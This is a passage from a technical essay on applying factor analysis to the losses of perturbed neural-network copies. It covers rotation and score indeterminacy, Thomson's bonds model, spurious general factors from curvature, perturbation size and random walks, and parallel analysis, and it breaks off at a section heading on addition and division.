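The same goes for other measures of how readable a solution is. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that combines the variance the factors explain with the sparseness of their loadings. With the recommended norms, the index is about 0.53 for the two-group solution and exactly 0 for the solution with a general factor and a contrast. Both solutions explain 64% of the variance, so the difference comes entirely from the sparseness of their loadings.

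Varimax also keeps the factors uncorrelated, which becomes awkward once the brackets and numerals correlate at 0.1. The best it can do is to give each token a loading of about 0.80 on its own factor and 0.06 on the other. An oblique rotation drops the requirement and lets the factors correlate. The model becomes

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ holds the correlations between factors. Loadings of exactly 0.8 and 0 then fit again, with a correlation of 0.1/0.64 ≈ 0.16 between the two factors.

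For perturbed networks, oblique rotation seems the better default. Separate mechanisms can vary together across copies because other training examples link their weights. The correlations in Φ may then depend on β and γ while the pattern of loadings stays the same. Forcing the factors to be uncorrelated would move that dependence into the loadings. However, oblique rotation allows any invertible change of axes, so the choice of solution depends even more on the preference for zeros.

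### When the data can fix the rotation

Anderson and Rubin's result depends on Gaussian factors. If two independent scores are Gaussian with equal variance, a scatter plot of them is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Maxwell proved in 1860 that no other distribution of independent variables has this symmetry. If independent factors have any other distribution, their axes can be identified from the data, up to the order and signs of the factors.

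Rohe and Zeng use this to argue that varimax does more than simplify the table. They prove that, given enough data, varimax recovers the true factors if the examinees are independent draws, the factors are independent of one another, and every factor has a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian variable and is generally higher for variables with heavier tails. Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has a kurtosis above 3, so Thurstone's search for zeros indirectly tested this condition.

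Their main illustration is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles by 102,660 words. Plotting the leading principal components in pairs shows streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lines the streaks up with the axes. But the general difficulty remains. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) rank language models by hidden capabilities estimated from right and wrong answers, and they describe factor models as "rotationally nonidentifiable".

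Perturbed copies of a network probably don't meet the conditions on the examinees' side. Near a regular minimum, the weight changes are roughly Gaussian, and the localizing bell curve makes them more so. If the losses respond almost linearly to these changes, the factor scores are sums of roughly Gaussian variables and so are roughly Gaussian too. Adding more copies would not help, because the distribution of scores would still be rotationally symmetric.

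Some curvature in the losses would help a little. If all the tokens in a group respond to a Gaussian weight change x in proportion to x + 0.1x², the squared term contributes only 2% of the variance but raises the kurtosis of the group's shared score to about 3.5. Flat minima have the opposite effect. In a direction where the average loss rises as the fourth power of the displacement, the Gibbs posterior on its own gives a kurtosis of about 2.2. Varimax selects for heavy tails, so with light-tailed scores it would favour the most thoroughly mixed axes over the true ones.

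Varimax also needs enough copies. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that with k factors it fails if there are fewer than about k² independent examinees. They prove that n examinees are sufficient if n is at least, up to a constant, the larger of k log n/(κ − 3)² and k² (log n)²/(κ − 3), where κ is the kurtosis. Lowering κ from 4 to 3.1 multiplies the first expression by 100 and the second by 10. If the 7,500 rows of the Inception table are worth about 800 independent ones, the k² limit alone would cap the number of recoverable factors at very roughly 28. Their calculation also assumes that the analyst sees a noiseless rotation of the true scores.

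The tokens offer a more promising route. Rohe and Zeng treat the two sides of the table alike, so an analyst can apply the same reasoning to the loadings by treating each token as a random draw from a large body of text. Most tokens in ordinary text are not closing brackets, and many probably have little to do with the mechanism that closes brackets. If a factor affects fewer than one token in six, its loadings are heavy-tailed even when its scores are Gaussian. The same rough rule would also allow more factors, up to about 100 with 10,000 tokens.

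This is an inference from the theorems, and nobody seems to have checked it on a table of perturbed copies. It could fail if noise in the final layer affects nearly every token, because the corresponding factor would not be sparse. It could also fail if the same tokens load on several factors, which breaks the independence condition. Estimated loadings are also never exactly zero, and sampling error in them blurs the streaks. An analyst can check the inference easily by plotting the loadings in pairs, computing their kurtosis, and comparing both with random Gaussian loadings that have the same covariances. If only the real loadings show streaks, the data are evidence for particular axes.

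Subtracting each examinee's average score before the analysis is a routine step, but it can spoil this check. Rohe and Zeng's procedure includes it as an option, and susceptibilities similarly subtract the average loss. In the six-token example, the subtraction removes the general direction completely and leaves only the contrast, so two separate skills would look like a single trade-off. In a large table where brackets and numerals are both rare, the subtraction would hardly affect them.

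### Scores that the loadings do not determine

Indeterminacy remains even when the rotation is settled. Edwin Wilson noticed this in 1928 while reviewing Spearman's book on the general factor of intelligence. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, explains Wilson's point by counting unknowns. In a table with N tokens, each copy has N losses. The factor model represents these losses with N specific parts and K common factors, so there are N + K unknowns, too many for the N losses to determine.

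With a single factor, every valid set of scores has the form

f = f̂ + u

Here f̂ is the best linear prediction of the factor from the token losses. Its variance is ρ², the square of its correlation with the factor, which is always less than 1. The remainder u accounts for the other 1 − ρ² of the factor's variance, and can be any variable that has this variance and is uncorrelated with every loss in the table. The model requires u because, as Johnson proves, no weighted sum of the observed scores can be a common factor.

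Louis Guttman worked out in 1955 how far apart two valid sets of scores can be. If f̂ + u is valid, so is f̂ − u. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is

ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

No valid pair has a lower correlation. When m tokens all load at λ on a single factor, ρ² = S/(1 + S), where S = mλ²/(1 − λ²). Some values:

| Tokens on the factor | Loading of each | ρ² | Lowest correlation between valid scores |
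|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If three tokens each have a loading of 0.5, two equally valid sets of scores can be uncorrelated. A copy might rank among the worst at brackets in one set and in the middle in the other. Sampling more copies does not change this, because the calculation already assumes the analyst knows the loadings exactly.

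Factor scores matter even to an analyst who only wants to name the factors, and Peeters calls it a misunderstanding to think otherwise. If two uncorrelated variables have the same loadings, the analyst can't determine from the loadings which one is the factor, and a name based on the loadings might fit either.

Psychologists mostly did not discuss the problem. Peter Schönemann revived it in the 1970s, and a 1978 history by James Steiger and Schönemann concluded that the most striking fact was "the tendency of the psychometric community to ignore the problem" (quoted in Johnson). Standard software still returns f̂ as the factor scores, usually without a warning about u.

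David Bartholomew replied in the 1980s that a factor is a random variable, that an examinee's answers narrow it down to a range, and that indeterminacy is just the width of that range. He concluded that an analyst should report the width, 1 − ρ², and continue with the analysis. This is sensible advice, but Peeters objects that it measures the problem without removing it, since the reported scores still have too little variance and still correlate with the specific parts, violating the model's assumptions. Johnson adds that u need not be Gaussian and could be skewed or have two peaks. One valid version of an ability could then have a small group of exceptional performers and another have none, and both would fit the same data equally well.

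### More tokens

The better reply is to add items. As the table shows, going from 3 tokens to 300 at a loading of 0.5 raises the lowest correlation between valid sets of scores from 0 to 0.98, so the choice between them hardly matters. *How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) suggests that estimated scores should share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and preferably 80% or 90%. At the same loading, reaching those levels requires 3, 12 and 27 tokens. A corpus contains far more closing brackets than that, whereas a psychologist may struggle to write 27 good questions about one narrow ability.

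Peeters proves that indeterminacy vanishes as the number of items (here, tokens) goes to infinity, provided that the number of factors stays finite and each factor affects a fixed share of the items as the table grows. If a factor affects only five tokens, having 10,000 in the table does not make it more determinate. Factors with weak loadings also need more tokens. It takes 9,900 tokens with loadings of 0.1 to determine a factor as well as 300 tokens with loadings of 0.5.

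Factors extracted from other factors are more indeterminate, because they seldom have many items. Psychologists often extract a general factor from the correlations between narrower ones, which then serve as its items. If ten narrow factors each load at 0.5 on a general factor, two equally valid sets of scores for the general factor can correlate as low as 0.54, even if thousands of tokens determine the narrow factors precisely.

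Johnson also raises the difficulty that new items can change the factor. Suppose four questions about rotating objects in the mind share a factor, and a psychologist adds a fifth about finding one's way around a town. The new factor might be the old one measured better or a broader ability to reason about space, and there may be no fact that settles which. If an analyst adds closing quotation marks to a set of closing brackets, a factor for brackets could likewise become a factor for closing whatever is open. An analyst can limit this by fixing the rule for choosing tokens in advance, such as "every closing round bracket in these documents", and checking that the loadings of the original tokens barely change as new ones are added.

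### What changes when the weights are known

Nobody can compute u for people, and it could reflect something about the brain that the test misses, or nothing at all. But the experimenter has every weight of every perturbed copy of a network, and each loss is a fixed function of those weights. Any factor that is a real property of a copy must also be a function of its weights, which rules out candidate factors whose u is a random number unrelated to the network.

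If a network has a million weights and its losses change linearly with them, a table of 10,000 tokens leaves at least 990,000 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting any loss in the table. There are just as many independent combinations of weights that are uncorrelated with all the losses, and an analyst could build u from any of them.

A toy network with four weights shows what knowing the weights does and doesn't settle. Let the changes in the weights b, c₁, c₂ and c₃ be independent across copies, each with variance 1. Three bracket tokens all depend on b, and each also depends on one private weight:

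loss on token i = 0.5b + 0.866cᵢ

The obvious common factor is b, and all three tokens load on it at 0.5. Guttman's formula gives a lowest correlation of 0 in this case, so there must be another valid factor that is unrelated to b. Flipping the sign of u produces it:

f* = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/√3

This factor, f*, is the combined effect of the three private weights and does not contain b. Yet each token loads on it at exactly 0.5, and the remainder of each loss is uncorrelated with f* and with the other remainders. Someone with only the scores could therefore never tell a shared bracket mechanism from the sum of three unrelated weights.

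Someone with access to the weights can compute both candidates for every copy, but that alone does not show which one is the skill. Changing the weights and rescoring the same three tokens doesn't either, because raising b by 1 raises each loss by 0.5, and so does raising all three private weights by 0.577. A fourth bracket that depends on b and on a private weight of its own separates the candidates, because its loss changes with b but not with f*. The remedy is again more tokens, but the experimenter can now calculate a candidate from the weights and then test it on tokens not used to construct it.

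The candidate b is simpler than f* only in some coordinates. In the original ones, b is one weight and f* is a sum of three. But a rotation of the four-dimensional weight space can make f* the first coordinate, and the equation for the losses then looks exactly as it did before, with f* in place of b. The localizing bell curve is the same after a rotation, so it doesn't favour either description. To prefer b, the analyst has to believe that the network's own parts, such as its weights, neurons or layers, are the right units, and mechanisms in real networks may not divide up that way. Full access to the weights has turned some of the indeterminacy back into a problem of choosing axes, this time in weight space.

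### Whether factors are real

On the realist reading, a factor exists in the examinees and causes their scores. The common factor model fits this reading well because in it, items correlate only through the factors they share. Johnson compares the model to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated events without a direct link have a common cause. Johnson also rejects treating u as a harmless fiction and keeping only f̂. A common factor needs u, so dropping it means giving up the claim that a common cause explains the correlations.

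On the descriptive reading, a factor only summarizes a table of covariances. Revelle calls factors "convenient fictions" that offer one of several ways to organize such a table. The choice of rotation is then less troubling, because one summary can be more convenient than another without being truer. But on this reading, "the network has a bracket skill" would mean only that losses on brackets tend to rise and fall together.

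Peeters takes a position in between. Peeters thinks an analyst may regard a factor as real, even if no one can name it, when the factor model describes the data adequately and the scores are close to determinate. Peeters also warns that naming a factor does not explain it. This position suits networks, which may well have skills that match no human category. But determinate scores do not fix the rotation. If the six-token example had 300 brackets and 300 numerals with the same loadings, the scores on the bracket and numeral factors would be almost perfectly determinate, and so would the scores on the general factor and the contrast. An analyst who took determinacy as proof that a factor is real would have to accept both pairs.

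Hood (2008) argues in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics* that psychologists' practice commits them to treating abilities as real, whatever they profess, and that this commitment does no harm. This debate tends to merge the question of whether abilities are real with the question of whether they are causes inside a person. Hood separates the two, and denies that the general factor of intelligence is such a cause. The factor describes how people differ from one another, and a model of those differences contains no information about the processes in any one person's head, though it does constrain theories about them.

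The gap is narrower for perturbed copies than for people, because the experimenter could reproduce any difference between copies in the original network by changing its weights. Psychologists cannot do the same with differences between people. Even so, the original network is only one row of the table, with a single score on each factor. A factor for brackets describes which predictions would get worse together if certain weights changed. The covariances alone do not show how the unperturbed network predicts a closing bracket.

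## How a general factor can appear without a general skill

Suppose nearly every pair of tokens in the table correlates positively, so that copies which predict brackets badly also tend to predict dates, verbs and commas badly. Psychologists call this a positive manifold, and they find it in almost any collection of mental tests. The leading factor then loads on every item with the same sign, and Spearman took it for a single ability behind all of them. *Structural Inference* reports a similar pattern in a small language model, where the first principal component of the susceptibilities was a "uniform mode" across the attention heads, the units that make up the attention layers.

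A general factor can appear without a general skill, because positive correlations between losses produce one regardless of what caused them. Some ways of perturbing and sampling the weights make unrelated losses rise together.

### Positive correlations are enough

By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a matrix whose entries are all positive has a single largest eigenvalue, and the entries of its eigenvector all have the same sign. In a correlation matrix, those entries are the weights of the first principal component. So when all the tests correlate positively (a positive manifold), the first component is always general, meaning it weights every test in the same direction.

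A short calculation shows how large this component must be. Rescale the N token losses to variance 1 and add them up. If r̄ is the average correlation between different tokens, the sum has variance N + N(N − 1)r̄. Dividing by N gives the variance along the direction that weights all tokens equally. The first component lies along the direction of greatest variance, so its eigenvalue is at least

1 + (N − 1) r̄

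With 10,000 tokens and an average correlation of 0.05 between their losses, the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is at least 501, while the average eigenvalue is 1. The first component therefore looks very large, although one token's loss typically explains about 0.25% of the variance in another's.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi measured how much variance a single factor can account for when no common cause produces the correlations. Shalizi filled correlation matrices for five variables with random numbers between 0 and 1 and kept the ones that were mathematically possible. Across a thousand matrices, one factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. When Shalizi limited the correlations to at most 0.5, the average was still 29%. These figures are comparable to those in intelligence research, where the general factor typically accounts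 for 40–60% of the variance according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, and about a third according to Shalizi.

Selecting the items can raise the share further. In Shalizi's first random example, the factor accounted for 56% of the variance, and dropping the one variable that fitted badly raised this to 68%. Discarding tokens because their losses correlate with little else would raise the share in the same way, which is another reason to fix the selection rule in advance.

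A single factor can account for a large share of the variance and still fit the correlations poorly. In Shalizi's example, two variables had a correlation of 0.24, but the one-factor model predicts 0.52, the product of their loadings. A formal test decisively rejected the model. Spearman's case for general ability rested on correlations that do match the products of the loadings.

### Many small causes can imitate one large one

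If a single factor causes all the correlations, any four tests satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄, because both sides equal the product of the four loadings. Spearman treated correlations that came close to this pattern as proof of a general factor. Thomson (1916) used dice to build a counterexample in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*.

Each die stood for one elementary cause, and the score on each of ten tests was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test only, and none counted towards more than five. Thomson and his students threw the full set 36 times, once for each imaginary schoolboy. Two tests that share dice have an expected correlation of

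r = shared dice / √(dice in one test × dice in the other)

so tests of 20 and 21 dice with five in common should correlate at 0.24. Spearman's criterion was an index that should come out near 1 when a general factor is present. For the four pairs of columns that met Spearman's standard for inclusion, it averaged 1.04.

Thomson had arranged these overlaps by hand, but random overlaps work too. Suppose there are M independent elements, each with variance 1. Test i uses each element with probability pᵢ, independently of the other tests, and adds up the ones it uses. Its score has a variance of about Mpᵢ, and tests i and j share about Mpᵢpⱼ elements. Their correlation is therefore about

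rᵢⱼ = Mpᵢpⱼ / √(Mpᵢ · Mpⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

This is exactly the one-factor pattern, with √pᵢ as the loading of test i. Tests that use 64%, 49% and 36% of the elements have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and their pairwise correlations are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A fourth test that uses 25% of the elements has a loading of 0.5 and correlates with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Spearman's condition holds, because 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.48 × 0.35 both equal 0.168, even though all four tests share fewer than 3% of the elements.

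Real overlaps differ slightly from their expected values, which an analyst could in principle detect. If the number of elements in each test is fixed, the correlation between tests i and j varies across random assignments with a standard deviation of √((1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)/M). For the first two tests, this is 0.019 with 500 elements. The sampling error with 1,000 examinees is about 0.022, which is enough to hide the deviation. With a million elements, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.0004, and reducing the sampling error to that size would take more than two million independent examinees.

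Thomson later called the elements bonds. Shalizi simulated a version of the model with 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence test. Each test used a random number of abilities, between 1 and 500, from a shared pool of 500, plus another 1 to 500 that no other test used. This made 2,766 abilities, all independent and equally variable, and only three of them entered all 11 tests. Shalizi gave 1,000 simulated people random values on every ability, then calculated each test score by adding up the abilities that test used, plus a little measurement noise.

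In the first run, one factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance, above the average of 29% over 1,000 repetitions. Its loadings ranged from 0.42 to 0.96. The standard check for whether a single factor is enough gave a p-value of 0.709, so there was no evidence that a second was needed. Shalizi points out that scores from real intelligence tests fail this check. The bonds formula predicts a loading of s/√(500t) for a test that uses s shared abilities and t abilities in total, which is within 0.03 of the fitted loading for all 11 tests.

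### The replies from Spearman's side

In the 1916 paper, Thomson called the existence of general ability "an entirely open question" as far as the mathematics goes. Thomson later became bolder. *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients* treats Spearman's pattern as a general question in probability, and by 1920 Thomson was calling the pattern the natural order among correlations.

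Tredoux (2025), who takes Spearman's side, denies that chance alone produces the pattern. The model assumes that every bond can contribute to any test, so in Tredoux's view the bonds are "general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The model also assumes a value of pᵢ for each test, which is in effect a general-factor loading, and does not explain why one test should draw on more bonds than another. J. C. M. Garnett argued in 1920 that a factor theory can always be rewritten in terms of many other variables by a change of coordinates, but that no one has to do so.

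Spearman argued in 1927 that the bonds model leaves no room for differences between people. A sum of many independent elements does vary little relative to its size. Thomson replied that people might differ in the number or quality of their bonds. He came close to conceding the point, since someone whose bonds are all of better quality has something very like a general ability.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on the bonds account, positive correlations are essentially a measurement artefact and would disappear if psychologists could write tests that each measured only one thing.

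In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests looking at the geometry of the scores instead of their correlations. With a single factor, different people's expected scores lie along a line, but with thousands of bonds, they don't have to. This seems unlikely to help with perturbed networks, because the specific parts of a copy's losses move them off the line even when there is a real common factor.

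One part of the dispute is easier to study in networks. Nobody has observed a bond in a brain, but an experimenter can list a network's weights, measure how strongly each token's loss depends on each weight, and count the weights that two tokens both depend on, so the pᵢ can be measured. Whether weights would behave like bonds is still an open question.

### Common damage

Thomson's bonds always add to a score, whereas raising a weight can increase one token's loss and decrease another's. If two tokens share 1,000 weights but the signs of their slopes are unrelated, the contributions to the first-order covariance mostly cancel, and the correlation is typically only about 0.03 in magnitude.

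Slopes also cannot produce a positive manifold across the full training data. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training tokens sum to zero, so their first-order covariances, including the variances, also sum to zero. Any positive covariances between some tokens must therefore be offset by negative ones between others. A positive manifold must come from curvature, unless it results from the selection of tokens or from a network that had not quite reached a minimum.

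Suppose the experimenter adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight, and approximate the loss on token i by a quadratic with gradient gᵢ and curvature matrix Hᵢ. The covariance between two losses is then

Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] = σ² gᵢᵀgⱼ + ½σ⁴ tr(HᵢHⱼ)

where tr denotes the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The curvature term is never negative when both matrices are positive semidefinite, meaning that neither loss curves downwards in any direction. Moving the weights either way along a curved direction then damages both predictions. Tokens that the network predicts almost perfectly come closest to meeting this condition, because their losses are already near zero and have little room to fall. For other tokens, individual terms can be negative, but the average over all pairs is ½σ⁴ tr(H²), where H is the curvature of the average loss, and this cannot be negative.

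For example, suppose two tokens have gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other, so the first-order covariance of their losses is zero. Both losses have a curvature of 4 in each of the same 100 weights. The correlation between the two losses is 0.07 when σ is 0.01, 0.67 when σ is 0.05, and 0.89 when σ is 0.1. The network is the same in each case, but larger perturbations make the losses appear to depend on a common ability.

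Suppose that, at the trained weights, token i's loss has no slope, and has the same curvature in a random fraction pᵢ of the weights and none in the rest. The squared change in each weight then acts like one of Thomson's bonds, always with a positive sign, and the expected correlation between tokens i and j is again √(pᵢpⱼ). The fluctuation–dissipation identity still holds, so extra training on one token would lower the expected loss on another, but only by keeping the copies closer to the trained values of the weights that affect both losses. The trained network itself would not get better at predicting either token.

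One way to detect common damage is to score every copy together with its mirror image, which has the same weight changes with signs reversed. Half the difference between the two losses on a token keeps the slope and cancels the curvature, while half their sum does the reverse. If the general factor appears in the half-sums but not in the half-differences, it describes damage. A rougher check is to halve σ, which cuts the slope term to a quarter and the curvature term to a sixteenth.

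However, a real general mechanism could also cause damage of this kind. If every prediction passes through the same few weights, disturbing them in either direction should hurt all the losses. What separates this case from bonds is the number of directions involved. When m directions contribute equally, the average loss rises by ½hσ²m, where h is the curvature in each, and the rise varies across copies with a standard deviation of ½hσ²√(2m). Therefore

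m = 2 × (average rise / standard deviation)²

For an average rise of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.35 gives about four directions, which would suggest a compact mechanism, while a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 5,000. Perturbing one layer at a time is a useful second check, because a mechanism confined to one layer should produce the general factor only when that layer is perturbed.

The formula also quantifies Spearman's objection. With a million equally curved directions, the standard deviation would be only 0.14% of the average rise, so the copies would hardly differ in general damage. General damage should therefore matter most when curvature is concentrated in relatively few directions, or when something else makes the copies differ.

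### Copies at different distances

Two losses that depend on completely separate weights can still rise together if some copies have larger perturbations than others. Adam and colleagues' proof that separate mechanisms have zero covariance requires the distribution of weights to split into independent parts. When the size of the perturbation varies between copies, the parts are not independent, because a copy with large changes in one set of weights probably has large changes in every other set.

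Suppose each token's loss depends on its own m weights, with equal curvature and no slopes. In half the copies the noise variance is 20% below average, and in the other half it is 20% above, so their distances from the trained network are about 10% below or above the typical distance. If V is the variance of the noise variance, measured relative to the square of its mean, the correlation between two tokens is

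r = mV / (mV + 2 + 2V)

Here V = 0.04, which gives:

| Weights used by each token | Weights in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.95 |

The effect grows with m because the independent noise averages out over many weights while the difference in size remains. A psychologist would get a similar result by testing six-year-olds and ten-year-olds and analysing them as one population. The older children would do better on most of the tests, and the general factor would mainly measure age.

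This hardly matters if an experimenter correctly samples from the bell curve alone, because with a million weights the distances differ by only about 0.07%. But an analyst can easily introduce larger differences by pooling copies drawn at several values of β and γ instead of analysing each setting separately.

A short burn-in can have the same effect, because SGLD starts at the trained weights and takes time to spread out. In the arithmetic transformer that Adam and colleagues studied, a weight that the training loss leaves free would reach 70% of its final variance after the 200 burn-in steps and 99.8% by the end of the chain. If all the weights behaved like this, two tokens that depended only on curvature in separate sets of 1,000 weights would correlate at about 0.76. Adam and colleagues found covariances close to zero between addition and division, so the effect was probably small in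 that network. The training loss also constrains the weights that matter to a task, so they reach their final spread sooner than free weights do.

This is easy to check because the experimenter knows each copy's distance from w₀. They can regress each token's loss on the squared distance and repeat the factor analysis on the residuals. If the general factor disappears, it reflected the size of the perturbation. Doing this separately for each layer is also worthwhile, since the total distance could stay constant while one layer's perturbations varied in size. Regressing on the average loss instead would be a mistake, because it would also remove a real general skill.

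### Chains that wander

The rows of an SGLD table come from a path through weight space, and even a path with no structure can have a dominant principal component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walk in which every step adds fresh random noise to the previous position. When the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps n, the principal component scores trace out cosine waves over time. The eigenvalue of component k is approximately proportional to n²/(π²k²), so its share of the variance in a long walk is

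6 / (π²k²)

This gives the first component 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that the result holds for any distribution of steps that has mean zero and varies in enough independent directions. The slowest wave accounts for the most variance because neighbouring positions are nearly the same.

Token losses that respond linearly to the weights behave the same way. The losses of two tokens that depend on separate random walks are usually correlated, and these correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.49 around zero. They are as likely to be negative as positive, so the leading component is large but not general. It becomes general when the losses also curve upwards, because the squared distance from w₀ grows in proportion to the number of steps and the losses rise together.

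In SGLD, the bell curve pulls the weights back, so their path is not a pure random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk that loses a fraction α of its displacement at every step, and found that it behaves like a pure random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. For weights that the training loss does not constrain, α is εγ/2, so this period lasts about five steps in the main Inception experiment and about 167 for the arithmetic transformer.

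Under the same theory, the first component of a single settled chain would account for about 4% of the variance over the 500 Inception draws and 43% over the 800 arithmetic draws. These estimates apply only to free weights, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein find that relatively few flat directions can dominate the principal components.

Plotting factor scores against step number should reveal the problem. The scores on a component produced by a random walk trace a slow half-wave from one end of the chain to the other, while the scores on a real factor in a well-mixed chain should rise and fall many times. Comparing separate chains also helps, since independent walks wander in different directions and their leading components should have unrelated loadings. But the upward drift caused by curvature would look the same in every chain because they all start at w₀, so the analyst still needs to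 check the distances even when the chains agree.

This problem is worse in tables that use training checkpoints as examinees, like the Gradient Institute's. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of an image classifier, ResNet-50-v2, during training and found that the component variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. The first component's variance was even larger than a random walk would produce, because training kept moving the weights in a consistent direction. A dominant first factor in such a table may reflect only that the network changed over time.

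### Noise from too few copies

Even with independent copies and completely unrelated tokens, a finite table has misleading eigenvalues. If S copies provide losses on N uncorrelated tokens, the largest eigenvalue of the sample correlation matrix is close to

(1 + √(N/S))²

With 200 copies and 10,000 tokens, this is about 65. The table's 199 nonzero eigenvalues must add up to 10,000, so they average about 50, and the smallest is about 37. A popular rule attributed to Kaiser keeps every factor whose eigenvalue is greater than one, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single item. Here it would keep all 199 factors, even though they are all noise.

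John Horn's parallel analysis (1965) replaces the fixed threshold with a simulated one. The analyst generates many tables of independent random numbers, each the same size as the real table, and calculates their eigenvalues. Each real eigenvalue is compared with the simulated ones of the same rank, starting with the largest, and factors are kept until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed most of its simulated counterparts. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used this method to decide how many factors described the behaviour of 80 AI models. They simulated 500 tables and required each real eigenvalue to exceed the 95th percentile of its simulated counterparts. They preferred this method to Kaiser's rule because Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors.

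Parallel analysis assumes independent rows, but successive SGLD rows are correlated. For the Inception table, the standard simulation would give a noise threshold of about 4.6. Using roughly 800 rows, the equivalent number of independent rows for free weights, raises the threshold to about 21, which is still too low. When the random-matrix calculation includes the correlation between successive rows, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 31. An analyst who used the standard simulation could therefore accept factors with eigenvalues of 10 or 20 that were pure noise.

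The analyst can make a better comparison table by shuffling the real data. For each token separately, the analyst randomly reassigns its losses to different chains, keeping the order of steps within each chain. This preserves how slowly each loss changes and any drift that all the chains share. It removes only the correlation between tokens that comes from scoring them on the same copies. A real factor must produce larger eigenvalues than the shuffled tables do.

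Another test is to predict losses that were not used to fit the factor. Hardy (2026), in *Refactor Analysis*, examined 200 public datasets of two-valued responses, such as right and wrong answers. The usual measures of how well one factor fitted the correlations were only weakly related to how well that factor could reconstruct the responses, especially in data withheld from the fit. Hardy proposes withholding a block of examinees and items together and predicting the responses in that block. For perturbed networks, the withheld examinees should be entire chains, because a row can be largely predicted from its neighbours in the same chain.

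A factor that comes from sampling noise should fail these tests, but one that comes from bonds, common damage or unequal perturbation sizes should pass them. These three causes produce real covariances that reappear in new copies and can predict new losses, so collecting more data only makes the resulting general factor easier to detect.

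## Tests on systems whose parts are known

Factors that reappear in fresh copies may still be the wrong ones. Comparing them with a known answer can show whether they are right. Researchers have made similar comparisons on simulated magnets, small networks that do arithmetic, and programs simple enough to read in full. These experiments test whether the covariances contain the right structure for a factor analysis to find, but none of the researchers fitted a common factor model.

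### Spins on a divided grid

In the simplest case, Elliott and Murfet simulated a walled grid of magnetic spins. Each spin, either +1 or −1, is an item in the score table, and each configuration of the grid is an examinee. At each temperature, they drew 20,000 configurations and computed the covariance between a probe spin in the left half and the total spin of each half.

Each spin directly influences only its neighbours, and its influence weakens with every step. The typical distance it reaches, called the correlation length, grows as the grid cools. At an inverse temperature β of 0.2, this length is short and both covariances are small. Even with 20,000 independent samples, the sampling error for the right half would be about 0.16, which could easily hide a weak link through the gap. The ratio of the two covariances peaks at β ≈ 0.35, where the probe is linked to much of its own half but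 can influence the other half only through the gap or across the grid's outer edges, which are joined.

Near β = 0.44, the critical point, the correlation length becomes as large as the grid. Any fluctuation that gets through the gap spreads across the whole right half, and the ratio falls towards 1. If all the spins always agreed, the ratio would equal the ratio of the halves' sizes, 200/180 ≈ 1.1. At still lower temperatures, the simulation gets stuck with most spins pointing one way, and both covariances drop to nearly zero because the spins barely vary. Elliott and Murfet compare this to a localized posterior, which also stays in one basin.

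A factor analysis of the spins would therefore probably find a separate factor for each half at β = 0.35 and a general factor near β = 0.44, even though the wall is the same. These values differ by only about a quarter, which is a reason to vary β in small steps when sampling weights and to distrust a general factor that appears only in a narrow range. An analyst still wouldn't know which β to choose, because locating the peak requires knowing which spins belong together. One remedy would be to include some groups of tokens whose relationship is known, and to use them to choose β and γ before looking at the other tokens.

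Elliott and Murfet's other experiment shows that a good temperature for one system may not suit another. They sealed the grid's outer edges and ran a wall across the right half. This left region A on the left, open to both of the others, and regions B and C on the right, separated by the wall. With two probes in each region and 20,000 samples at β = 0.44, every probe covaried most with its own region, at about 25 to 41. Probes in B and C had covariances of only 0 to 1 with each other's regions, but about 11 to 16 with A. This wall was therefore easy to detect at the temperature that hid the other one. Sealing the edges had removed the route between B and C across them and left the spins there with fewer neighbours.

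Of the two probes in A, the upper one had a covariance of 15 with B and 3 with C, while the lower one had 4 with B and 13 with C. Both spins belonged only to A, but each was close to another region. An analyst who saw only these numbers might wrongly conclude that each spin combined two skills.

In both experiments, Elliott and Murfet supplied the regions and used the covariances to place the probes in them. Finding the regions from the individual spins would be harder, and closer to what factor analysis has to do with tokens.

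### Addition and division in one network

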